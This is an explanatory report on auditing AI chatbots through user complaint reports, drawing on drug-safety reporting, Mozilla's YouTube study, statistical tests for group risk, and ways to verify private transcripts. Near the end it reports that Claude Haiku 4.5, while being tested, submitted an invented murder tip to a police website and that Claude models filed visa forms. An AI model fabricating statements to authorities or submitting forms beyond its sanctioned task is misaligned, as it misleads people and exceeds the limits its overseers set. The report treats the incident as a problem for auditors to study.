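To measure the rate, researchers monitor a group of patients closely, record the side effects they find, and check how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, so p was 6%. In the middle half of the studies, p ranged from 2% to 18%.

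That range is very wide for estimating the number of cases from reports. A hundred reports would mean about 560 cases if p were 18%, but 5,000 if it were 2%. Half of the studies found rates outside the 2% to 18% range.

People do not reliably report severe reactions either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. The reaction is hard for doctors to overlook, but the national reporting programme received reports of only 4% of the episodes.

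| Side effects | Share reported |
|---|---|
| All kinds (median of 37 studies) | 6% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs (median of 19 studies) | 15% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada (674 episodes) | 4% |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction (80 patients) | 48% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre (81 patients) | 72% |

The Canadian and Australian studies both covered severe skin reactions, but the Australian reporting rate was 18 times the Canadian rate. Staff at the Australian centre may have been unusually conscientious, or its reporting system may have been easier to use. Either way, an auditor can't apply a reporting rate from one setting to another.

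Where people report serious cases more often than mild ones, serious cases make up a larger share of reports than of actual cases. In five studies of general practice, the median reporting rate was 5% for all side effects and 20% for the more serious ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 side effects are serious. At those rates, the regulator would receive 50 reports, and 20 of them (40%) would be about serious side effects, even though only 10% of all the side effects were serious.

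These rates may also be too high, because close monitoring can miss side effects that nobody reported. They mostly describe reporting by health professionals, who have more reason than patients to know about the system. A review of 21 studies, summarised in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*, found that many patients did not know about reporting systems or were confused about how they worked. Those who did report often wanted to spare other patients the same experience.

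By a rough estimate, Mozilla's volunteers reported one in ten of the rule-breaking videos they watched, which is within the usual range for reporting the side effects of medicines. But those volunteers had installed a tool for reporting videos. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may not know of any way to report it except the thumbs-down button.

### What patients add to professionals' reports

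Patients' reports are not obviously worse than professionals'. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17,897 reports about three classes of diabetes medicine. It compared how often patients and professionals filled in details such as the patient's age, the outcome and how the patient took the medicine.

| | Patients and other consumers | Health professionals | Drug companies |
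|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Canadian reports | 4% | 41% | 55% |
| Details filled in, Canada | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| Share of UK reports | 7% | 69% | 24% |
| Details filled in, UK | 80% | 82% | 69% |

A complete form can still be wrong. The public databases also left out how long after taking the medicine the reaction began, a detail so important that a standard scoring tool halves a report's score if it is missing. Dedefo and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of whether reports contained enough clinical information to judge if the medicine caused the reaction. In that study, 63% of professionals' reports and 54% of patients' reports did, a fairly modest difference.

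The drug companies' reports often began with a patient or doctor contacting the company, which then had to pass the report on to the regulator. Details may have been lost on the way, or the company may never have received them. This is a good reason to let people report directly to a public body, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because a chatbot company may have the whole conversation, while a drug company does not normally hold the patient's medical records.

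Patients also report things that professionals leave out. A systematic review cited by Dedefo and colleagues found that 11% to 35% of the side effects patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports, and 6% to 66% were missing from the patients' medical records. According to *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, patients describe how severe their symptoms were and how they affected everyday life.

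These figures don't show how many of the extra side effects were real. A side effect that only the patient reported could be a symptom the doctor never asked about, or an unrelated headache that the patient blamed on the medicine.

The patients who report can also be quite different from those whom professionals report on. *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance* compared 67,526 patient reports with 371,653 professional reports in France between 2011 and 2020:

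| | Patients' reports | Professionals' reports |
|---|---|---|
| About women or girls | 79% | 55% |
| About people aged 75 or over | 6% | 26% |
| About serious side effects | 26% | 63% |

Patients' reports alone would show few problems among the oldest people, although professionals reported many. The gap in seriousness does not appear in every comparison. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a British comparison from 2005 to 2007 in which patients and professionals reported similar proportions of serious cases.

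An auditor of a chatbot could likewise collect reports from people other than its users, such as teachers, doctors and relatives. Relatives were the first to complain about some of the delusions that developed during conversations with ChatGPT. A problem that one group misses might be obvious to another, though the combined reports would still not be a representative sample.

### Why reports can rise when the risk does not

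When people report only 6% of side effects, the number of reports can rise a lot without the drug causing any more harm. For example, a television programme that raised the reporting rate to 12% would double the number of reports.

Some of the new reports may also be about old events. In France, patients sent their reports an average of 241 days after the side effect, compared with 150 days for professionals. A news story could prompt people to report reactions they had months or years earlier, and a graph of reports by date of arrival would then make it look as if harm had suddenly increased. Plotting the reports by the date of the side effect would help reveal this. An auditor of a chatbot could likewise plot reports by the date of the conversation.

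A new product can have a similar effect. Doctors and patients may give extra attention to an unfamiliar drug, as users may to a new chatbot. Dividing the number of reports by the number of users corrects for growth in use, but not for this extra attention.

### From a signal to an investigation

Regulators therefore treat an unusual number of reports as a signal to investigate, not as a measurement of risk. According to Dedefo and colleagues, regulators assess individual cases by looking at when the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine, whether it returned when the patient started again, and what else could have caused it.

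They also look for patterns across many reports. One common method, disproportionality analysis, compares the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix for others. Suppose liver injuries make up 40 of 1,000 reports about a drug, or 4%, but only 1% of reports about other drugs. Liver injuries then make up four times the expected share of the drug's reports, which is a reason to look more closely at it.

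The comparison does not require the number of people who took the drug, and it is unaffected if people report all of the drug's side effects more readily. Publicity about one side effect is a bigger problem because it can create a signal by itself. For example, a drug might have 10 reports of liver injury and 960 of other things, which is the normal share of about 1%. If a news story about liver injuries quadruples the reporting rate for those alone, there will be 40 reports of them and still 960 others, raising the share to 4%.

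Further research then has to establish whether the drug is responsible. If it is, the regulator may change the drug's label or take other action.

Reports can also help refine a concern that began elsewhere. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors first noticed individual cases, and early discussion did not identify who was most at risk. Later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US vaccine system, helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. A statistical test that Dai and colleagues published in 2025 needed only a fraction of the reports to identify groups known to be at higher risk.

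A company could investigate many signals about a chatbot much faster than a regulator can investigate a drug. If users complain that an updated chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, the company can put the same 10,000 questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers. This comparison would be less useful for harms that develop over weeks of conversation. To study those, the company would need long records from real users.

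Reports can also help an agency with few staff decide where to send its inspectors. In their survey of audits in other fields, Raji and colleagues found that public inspections seem more likely to start with a complaint or an estimate of risk than to cover everyone. But an agency that inspected only in response to complaints would overlook places where people don't know how to complain or don't realise anything is wrong.

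### Complaints that go to the company

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, passes each complaint it receives about a bank or lender to the company, which has to respond. Customers may get their own problem fixed, and the company can check what they say against its records. But the company can answer 500 similar complaints one by one without anyone asking whether they have a common cause.

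Dai and colleagues contrast this with VAERS, whose staff look for patterns across reports. They add that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the finance complaints have not led to any further enforcement or legislation. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an agency can use complaints to choose which companies to investigate without mentioning the complaints in the resulting case. Testing the claim would require tracing the bureau's enforcement cases back to what prompted them.

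Their argument does not depend on that claim. They cite several academic studies that found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together. The same complaints that are used to help individual customers can therefore also be used to look for wider problems, if someone has that job.

What people report probably also depends on what the system offers them. Someone who complains about a bank may hope to get their money back, while someone who reports a vaccine reaction can mostly hope to help others. If an AI company answered complaints with refunds, it would probably get many complaints about billing and fewer about bad advice that a refund could not put right, so its complaints would misrepresent which harms are most common.

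### Designing a system for AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, looked at 11 American reporting systems, most of them in medicine, transport and cybersecurity, for lessons about AI. They recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and letting users and others report less severe harms voluntarily.

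They want the compulsory list to start short because a vague or broad one could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. A short list is sensible for harms people already know about, but before April 2025, few people writing one would have thought to include a chatbot that flattered its users. A voluntary channel could catch problems like that only if its form let people describe something unexpected and someone read the descriptions.

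Gailmard and colleagues also suggest that developers may not report problems because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter regulation. The US aviation system gives people who report safety problems some protection from penalties such as suspension of a pilot's licence, and keeps their identities out of the public data. Chatbot users rarely risk a penalty, but they may have to hand over an embarrassing conversation, so confidentiality could matter just as much to them.

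Gailmard and colleagues concede that reports cannot show the size of a risk without data on how much people use the system. A regulator could require AI companies to supply that data, along with more specific figures such as the number of conversations about medicines, but the share of problems that people report would still be unknown.

### What the law now offers the public

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone complain to the relevant authority if they have "grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act. They do not have to prove the infringement or show that it harmed them.

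The right has applied since 2 August 2026, when, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's remaining provisions took effect, except those the EU had postponed. The postponed provisions include most obligations for "high-risk" systems, which will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so someone treated badly by such a system may not yet have an infringement to allege.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has an online complaint form. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the form covers AI systems within very large platforms, including YouTube, and most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT appears to fit the second description. National authorities handle complaints about other systems.

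A person in the EU could therefore use the form to complain about YouTube's recommender, but they would have to allege a breach of the AI Act, and recommending a horrible video is not necessarily one. In its *AI Act complaints tool*, the European Commission also tells people not to use the form for breaches of other EU laws, which would include the Digital Services Act.

California has a separate channel under SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" through the same portal as developers, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, published by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

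The definition of such an incident is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The mother's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's delusions would probably not have met this definition.

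The text of the law, reproduced by CounselStack, sets out what a report must contain and what the state has to do with it. The two channels compare as follows:

| | EU complaint form | California portal |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must allege | An infringement of the AI Act | A critical safety incident |
| What they must provide | Name, contact details, country and a detailed description | Date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
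| Supporting documents | Optional | Not among the required items |
| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account in its supervision | Nothing, though it may review the report |

Both channels require little proof, but they accept only allegations that fit a legal category, and most user reports would not. Someone who got bad medical advice from a chatbot can describe what happened but may not know which article of the AI Act it might infringe. The EU form also requires people to identify themselves, which may deter those whose evidence is a private conversation. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through a separate tool, but only from people with a professional connection to an AI company or to an organisation using its systems.

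Outside auditors will learn little from either channel about how often people report. The Commission treats complaints as confidential and does not state on its page about the form how many it has received. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. It is required to review developers' reports but not the public's, so the summary may leave out reports from the public.

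## What can be inferred statistically from reports alone

An auditor who has only reports can't tell how common a harm is, but may still be able to show that one group of users suffers it more than others. This requires an assumption about how differently the groups report. In the method Dai and colleagues published in 2025, the auditor assumes a maximum for that difference and then calculates the smallest gap in harm consistent with the reports.

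### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the reports about dangerous advice, or 1.75 times their share of users. They may get dangerous advice more often than other users, or they may just be more likely to report it.

Dai and colleagues describe reporting behaviour with the report-to-incidence ratio, the chance that a person sends a report divided by the chance that a person experiences harm. If 100 of 10,000 people experience harm and 15 send a report, the ratio is 15 / 100, or 0.15. This is not the same as the reporting rate, because some of the 15 reports may be false.

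The definition means that any group's rate of reports equals its rate of harm multiplied by its ratio. Dividing the group's figures by the average for all users gives

group's report rate / average report rate = relative risk × (group's ratio / average ratio)

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The auditor doesn't know either report rate without a denominator, but can still calculate the left-hand side. It equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, which is 17.5% / 10% = 1.75 for the teenagers.

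Now suppose the left-hand side is at least β, and the auditor is willing to assume that the group's ratio is at most b times the average. Then

relative risk ≥ β / b

In an example from Dai and colleagues, β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The teenagers would be at least 40% more likely than the average user to get dangerous advice. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same reports would be consistent with no extra danger.

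The reports can't show what b is, and it can be large even if nobody's willingness to complain depends on their group. Dai and colleagues showed this with 2019 records of applications to three large US mortgage lenders. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They simulated complaints from rejected applicants, whose chance of complaining depended only on their finances, and looked for harmed groups among 115 combinations of race, sex and age.

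| Who complains most | Highest ratio in any group, relative to average | Complaints before the first alarm | True relative risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 2.3 | 1,073 | 1.72 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 718 | 1.68 |

The last two columns are averages over 100 random orderings, using β = 1.4 and the betting-style test described below. An auditor who assumed b was 1.25 would have been wrong about at least one group in all three simulations. The ratios differed because some groups included more rejected applicants whose complaints did not meet the definition of harm.

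The flagged groups were still worse off than average, because the bound describes a worst case that most groups were not close to. The method did less well with a quicker, approximate test. When applicants with poor finances complained most and β was 1.6, the first groups flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

### Separating true reports from false ones

Dai and colleagues also give a version that treats true and false reports separately. Let T be the chance that a harmed member of the group sends a report, divided by the average report rate for all users. Let F be the same figure for members who were not harmed. If a share h of the group experiences harm, its report rate relative to the average is T × h + F × (1 − h). When this is at least β, and T is larger than F, rearranging gives

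h ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

This is a minimum for the group's actual rate of harm, as well as for its rate relative to other groups. In the paper's example, β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, so at least half of the group experienced harm.

T would usually be far higher than 2 when harm is rare, because the average report rate is tiny. In the earlier example of system A, 1% of sessions were harmful. Users reported 5% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so the average report rate was 0.149%. That makes T about 33.6 and F about 0.67. If a group with the same reporting habits sent 1.5 times its share of the reports, at least (1.5 − 0.67) / (33.6 − 0.67), or 2.5%, of its sessions would be harmful.

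That is 2.5 times the average rate of harm, although the group sent only 1.5 times its share of reports. Most of system A's reports were false, and false reports came from every group at the same rate, which hid much of the real difference. But a small change in the assumptions would eliminate this result. If users in this group sent false reports after 0.22% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%, F would be about 1.5 and the bound would fall to zero.

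### How much of the country gap could be reporting

The same reasoning shows how much Mozilla's finding about countries depends on equal reporting. The extension counted viewing, so there is no need to know each group's share of users. The rate in countries where English is not the main language can be divided directly by the rate elsewhere, which gives 17.5 / 11.0, or 1.59. Dividing it by the largest plausible difference in reporting gives the smallest true difference:

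| How many times as readily the non-English group might report | Smallest true ratio of regrettable videos |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 1.59 |
| 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 2.2 | 0.72 |

If the volunteers outside English-speaking countries were up to 1.25 times as likely to report a regrettable video as those in English-speaking countries, they still encountered at least 27% more of these videos. If they were 1.6 times as likely, there may have been no gap, and if they were 2.2 times as likely, the volunteers in English-speaking countries could have encountered more.

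The last row uses the 2.2-fold rise in feedback that came with Mozilla's more convenient button. The rise shows that reporting can change by more than the whole gap between countries while YouTube stays the same. It doesn't show that reporting differed by as much between countries, because volunteers in the first study all used the same form.

Reporting more "readily" can also mean reporting more videos that broke no rules. Suppose both groups saw 20 rule-breaking videos in every 10,000 and reported two of them. If the non-English group also reported 15.5 acceptable videos and the English group reported nine, the totals would be 17.5 and 11.0 reports per 10,000 videos. The gap would come entirely from reports of acceptable videos, with no difference in exposure to rule-breaking videos or in the likelihood of reporting them.

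Mozilla could have partly solved this problem. Its research assistants had judged a third of the reports, so it could have compared the rates of reports they considered justified in each group of countries. This would have excluded complaints about acceptable videos, leaving only differences in how often people reported unacceptable ones.

### Checking after every report

Reports arrive over time, and an auditor would want to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence was sufficient. But an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the auditor runs it once. With a 5% error rate and ten evenly spaced checks on the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with further checks.

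Dai and colleagues solve this with a test that works like a series of bets. For each group, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Before looking at each report, the auditor bets that it will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group sent exactly β times its share of reports. The balance then changes as follows:

new balance = old balance × [1 + λ × (X − β × u)]

Here X is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and u is the group's share of users. The size of the bet is λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor must choose before seeing the report.

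Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, with β = 2 and λ = 0.5. A report from the group multiplies the auditor's balance by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. If the group sends a smaller share, the auditor loses money on average.

If a balance doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every report and raise the alarm at $10, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. Testing 29 groups at once requires a threshold of $290 to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%.

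If the group in the example actually sent half of all reports, its balance would typically grow by about 12% per report and pass $290 after about 50 reports. The real test reaches a decision faster by adjusting λ along the way to bet more on groups that keep appearing.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues applied the test to the myocarditis reports that VAERS received after COVID-19 vaccinations. They processed the reports in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and a 10% limit on false alarms, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β = 3, it flagged the men aged 18 to 29 after 80 reports, on 5 April.

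The exact number of reports the test needs to flag a group depends partly on the order in which they arrive. In about 80 of 100 random orderings of the reports, the test had flagged a group by the hundredth report.

The alarm shows that young men sent or were the subject of more than twice their share of the reports. If their report-to-incidence ratio was at most 1.25 times the average, their relative risk was at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. If doctors were twice as likely to look for and report myocarditis in young men, the alarm alone would not establish any extra risk.

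It also would not show that the vaccine was responsible, because young men might develop myocarditis more often than other people anyway. Dai and colleagues note that existing monitoring systems usually compare reports with the historical rate of an illness, sometimes separately for each group. That comparison would address this problem, but their bounds on reporting behaviour would have to be rederived for it.

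The researchers also chose myocarditis knowing it had turned out to be a real problem. They suggest that doctors' early case studies could have led an auditor to look for it, but the auditor would have needed to suspect it by 23 March. The alternative is to watch many illnesses at once. Watching 1,000 illnesses in each of 29 groups would raise the threshold from $290 to $290,000. In the betting example, the group would then need about 110 reports to reach it, instead of 50. The delay would be manageable for a common problem but long for an illness that produces two reports a month.

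### What the auditor has to know beforehand

The auditor must choose the harm, the groups and the value of β, and must know what share of the relevant population each group makes up. For the vaccine study, that meant the share of vaccinated people who were men aged 18 to 29. The US government's data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex, but not by both together, so Dai and colleagues estimated each combination by multiplying the separate figures. This assumes the same mix of men and women at every age.

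Mistakes in these shares affect the result. If an auditor believes a group makes up 7% of the population when it really makes up 10%, a test for twice the group's share will use a threshold of 14% of reports, which is only 1.4 times its true share. The shares can also change over time, for instance when a vaccine becomes available to younger people. Dai and colleagues say the test can be extended to handle this, but their main analysis treats the shares as known.

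An AI company may know its users' countries and languages, and perhaps their ages, but an outside auditor might have to rely on a survey. The auditor also has to choose whether to compare a group's share of reports with its share of users or its share of conversations. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but have 20% of its conversations, they will send about 20% of the reports even if their conversations are no more dangerous than anyone else's. The auditor could correctly say that a teenager is more likely to encounter harm than the average user, but not that the chatbot gives teenagers worse answers.

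Reports also have to include the person's group. If many adults leave the age field blank and most teenagers fill it in, discarding the reports with no age will make teenagers look over-represented.

The simplest version of the test also assumes that each report is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of people. A news story about teenagers and chatbots could suddenly change that mix. The test would then detect a real change in who was reporting, even if the chatbot had not changed.

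### Learning from repeated reports of the same problem

City governments have a similar problem with complaints about fallen trees. Few complaints from a neighbourhood may mean that few trees have fallen there or that residents rarely report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports of the same incident to distinguish these explanations.

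The first report establishes that the incident exists, and the speed at which others follow shows how readily people report it. The estimated reporting rate is the total number of later reports divided by the total time the incidents were observed after their first reports. In the main analysis of New York, observation ends when the city inspects or starts work on the tree, or after 100 days.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 fallen trees in the records, and the city inspects every tree ten days after the first report, giving 1,000 tree-days of observation in each neighbourhood. If residents send 100 further reports in the first neighbourhood and 50 in the second, the reporting rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per tree per day. Assuming that people report independently and at a steady rate, the first report arrives an average of ten days after a tree falls in the first neighbourhood and 20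 days after in the second. A tree that lay there for only ten days would go unreported 37% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second.

The count has to exclude first reports because every tree in the records has one, however rarely people report. Including them would make the reporting rate look too high. Liu and colleagues prove that the rate of incidents cannot be separated from the rate of reporting using records without duplicates.

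They applied the method to reports about street trees in New York and found that people took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical serious hazard in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less obvious damage to roots, sewers or pavements, they took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others, even after adjusting for the type and seriousness of the problem. Given this variation, a 1.6-fold difference between Mozilla's two groups of countries would not be surprising.

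The comparisons are more reliable than the exact delays. Far more trees had no second report than a steady reporting rate would produce, so the model treats about two thirds of incidents as ones that would get no further reports during the observation period. The comparisons were similar without this adjustment, but the adjustment makes it harder to say how long an average tree waits for a report.

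Inspections provide another way to correct for bias in complaints. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a model by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that combines 9.6 million New York complaints with a million government inspection ratings. There are fewer ratings, but they don't depend on who complains, so they serve the same purpose as a random sample of sessions. The results showed that residents of higher-income neighbourhoods reported problems at higher rates.

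### Why chatbot answers rarely have duplicates

This method relies on duplicate reports of the same incident, such as two passers-by reporting one fallen tree. Normally only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, so an auditor who treats each conversation as a separate incident will have no duplicates and cannot use the method. Liu and colleagues say that it is designed for public incidents with independent witnesses and does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat.

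YouTube videos are more promising, since many people can watch and report the same one. The relevant measure is how many volunteers watched a video after the first report, not how many days passed. This number can't be calculated from Mozilla's data, because the extension recorded the videos volunteers watched only if they reported them or included them in a trail.

An auditor of a chatbot could instead group reports by fault. For example, 40 people might report different conversations in which the chatbot said that a certain painkiller was safe to take with alcohol. The fault then corresponds to the tree. It might appear with one update and disappear with another, and many people could encounter it independently in between.

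This would help the auditor estimate how long such faults go unnoticed, but not what share of affected users report them. A common fault that few people report would still look the same as a rarer one that many report. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to find out how many people encountered the fault, perhaps by searching the company's logs for questions about the painkiller.

Grouping reports incorrectly can also distort estimates of how readily people report faults. When three bugs affected Claude in 2025, many users made the same complaint, that the model had got worse. Treating these complaints as reports of one fault would have made people seem readier to report each bug than they were. Splitting the reports of one fault into many small groups would make people seem less ready to report it.

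Software can suggest groups by finding similar descriptions, but the sequential test's guarantee holds only if the auditor chose what to test before seeing the reports. If the auditor tests an unusual cluster on the same reports in which the software found it, a false alarm becomes more likely. The simplest solution is to test the pattern only on reports that arrive later. Dai and colleagues (2026) describe extending sequential tests from a single hypothesis to more complex settings as an open technical problem.

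Publicity is harder to deal with. Once a screenshot of the painkiller answer goes viral, people may look for the fault and report it because others have. Their reports are genuine, but they no longer show how quickly someone would have reported the fault without the publicity.

### When people coordinate false reports

All these methods can fail if people organise to send false reports. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews, as a reason to take this risk seriously.

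Suppose teenagers make up 10% of users and send 100 of 1,000 genuine reports, so there is no sign that they suffer more harm than other users. A campaign group then submits 150 invented reports in the names of teenagers. Teenagers now appear to account for 250 of 1,150 reports, or 2.17 times their share of users. An auditor who assumes that b is at most 1.25 would conclude that teenagers' relative risk is at least 1.74, when it is really 1.

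The sequential test does not protect against false reports. With the bets in the earlier example, 17 false reports in a row from one group would turn $1 into more than $290. The alarm would be correct that the group was sending more than twice its share of reports, but it would be a mistake to treat those reports as evidence of harm.

False reports can also hide a problem, and someone could submit them to protect a company's reputation. If a group that makes up 10% of users sends 300 of 1,000 genuine reports, it sends three times its share. Adding 1,000 invented reports attributed to people outside the group would reduce this to 300 of 2,000, or 1.5 times its share, and a test with β = 2 would probably miss it.

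Invented duplicates can also make an auditor underestimate how long faults go unreported. If real users send five further reports about a fault in 100 days, the estimated wait for a first report is 20 days. Adding twenty invented reports would cut the estimate to four days. The auditor might then conclude that users report such faults quickly and that few remain hidden.

Liu and colleagues used anonymous caller IDs from the city's parks department to remove repeat reports by the same person. This also limits the influence of sincere but unusually active people, like the volunteer who sent Mozilla 231 reports. It doesn't stop 150 people from sending one false report each, or one person from using 150 accounts.

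An auditor can get more protection by checking a random sample of reports from any group the test flags. In the teenagers example, 150 of the 250 reports are invented, so a sample of 20 would contain about 12 invented ones. That would be enough to show that the alarm was unreliable, provided the auditor could tell invented conversations from real ones.

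## How a report from a private AI session could be verified

Checking a complaint about a private chatbot conversation involves five questions. Is the reporter a real person, and not someone sending many reports under different names? Did the exchange happen as shown? Is the record complete? Does the fault recur? Was the output harmful by a stated standard?

An auditor doesn't always need all five answers. One authentic and complete transcript of a harmful exchange is enough to show that a fault exists, whoever sent it. To compare groups or follow a trend, the auditor has to count people, so someone who reports one conversation under 50 names can distort the results. Whether the fault recurs matters most to the engineers fixing it and to anyone who wants to know whether an update has removed it.

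### Is the reporter a real and distinct person?

The usual check is to make people confirm an email address. New addresses are free, so this stops only careless cheating. A passport check would stop almost everyone from reporting twice, but it would also deter most people who were only annoyed by a bad answer. Researchers can instead recruit reporters through a survey company that already knows its members, but then they lose reports from everyone else.

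Mozilla asked volunteers for very little information but gave each one a random ID, which was enough to show that 231 reports came from a single source. But an ID like this usually identifies a copy of the software, not a person. Someone who installs the extension on two computers would count as two volunteers, and a couple who share a computer would count as one. The auditor also can't use a random ID to contact a volunteer with questions.

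This was a reasonable trade-off for public videos, which anyone could check without knowing who had complained. An auditor has more reason to want the reporter's name when the conversation was private, because the reporter's word may be most of the evidence. But the conversation may be about the reporter's health or marriage, which gives them more reason to withhold their name.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The experts the researchers consulted pointed out that anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but makes it harder to ask follow-up questions and check claims. The researchers then designed a reporting form that makes contact details optional and explains why they help.

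Their design also uses one-way hashes, which are codes computed from something like an email address. The same address always produces the same code, so an organisation can spot repeat reporters without storing their addresses. However, a person with ten addresses can appear to be ten reporters. Someone with a list of likely addresses could also compute their codes and look for a match, unless the calculation includes a secret key.

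Another option is to divide the work between two organisations. One checks users' identities and keeps their names, while the other receives the transcripts under code numbers and sends any questions for users through the first. Neither has both the name and the conversation, unless the conversation reveals who the user is, as long ones often do.

### When software files the report

Some reports may not come from a person. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal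 data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip sounded sincere. Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and named a street mentioned on the page. But the website had no description of the killer, so an attentive reader could have caught the lie by comparing the tip with the page. Auditors can make similar comparisons. For example, if a user complains about a chatbot feature, auditors can check whether the chatbot already had it on the date the user gives.

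The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The filter worked in this case, but filters also discard sincere messages, so an auditor who uses one should read a random sample of the messages it discards.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company has found of this and similar behaviour had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police, so false reports can be an accidental by-product of testing an AI agent on the open web. Someone who wanted to mislead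 an auditor could use the same kind of software to submit thousands of complaints, each with its own invented transcript, enough to set off or hide a statistical alarm.

People may use a chatbot to write up something that really happened, particularly in a second language, so it would be a mistake to reject every report that looks machine-written. A report's style is weak evidence of whether the exchange took place.

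### Did the exchange happen as shown?

Forged screenshots have already confused the public debate about AI errors. In May 2024 Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, to everyone in the United States. People soon posted screenshots of bizarre answers. Quartz describes viral examples that suggested adding glue to pizza, eating a rock a day, and jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a response to depression.

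In *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged some "odd and erroneous" summaries but said that people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some of the fakes implied that Google had given dangerous answers. Anyone who saw only the screenshots had no reliable way to tell which were real. Google could check its own records, but it had an interest in calling embarrassing answers fake.

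Forging a screenshot takes no skill with images. A browser lets its user change the text of any page on their own screen, and an ordinary screenshot of the altered page shows no sign of editing. Other kinds of evidence are harder to fake, but each requires the auditor to trust someone:

| Evidence | Who the auditor must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or pasted text | The reporter | Anyone can change the words in seconds |
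| Shared link | The company | The page can disappear, and may omit the user's settings |
| Capture by a browser extension | The reporter and the extension's developer | The reporter can alter the page before the extension reads it |
| The provider's logs | The company | It may have deleted the record or may refuse to look |
| Cryptographic proof of what the server sent | An independent notary | It is slow and technically demanding |

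Some chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. The page comes from the company's website, so the reporter can't alter it just by changing the text on their screen. An auditor can check the page in a minute, but should save a dated copy immediately in case the user or the company takes it down. Anyone who obtains the link may be able to read the conversation, so sharing it puts the user's privacy at risk. Some services also let users rewrite the model's replies, so a genuine page could contain words that the model never produced.

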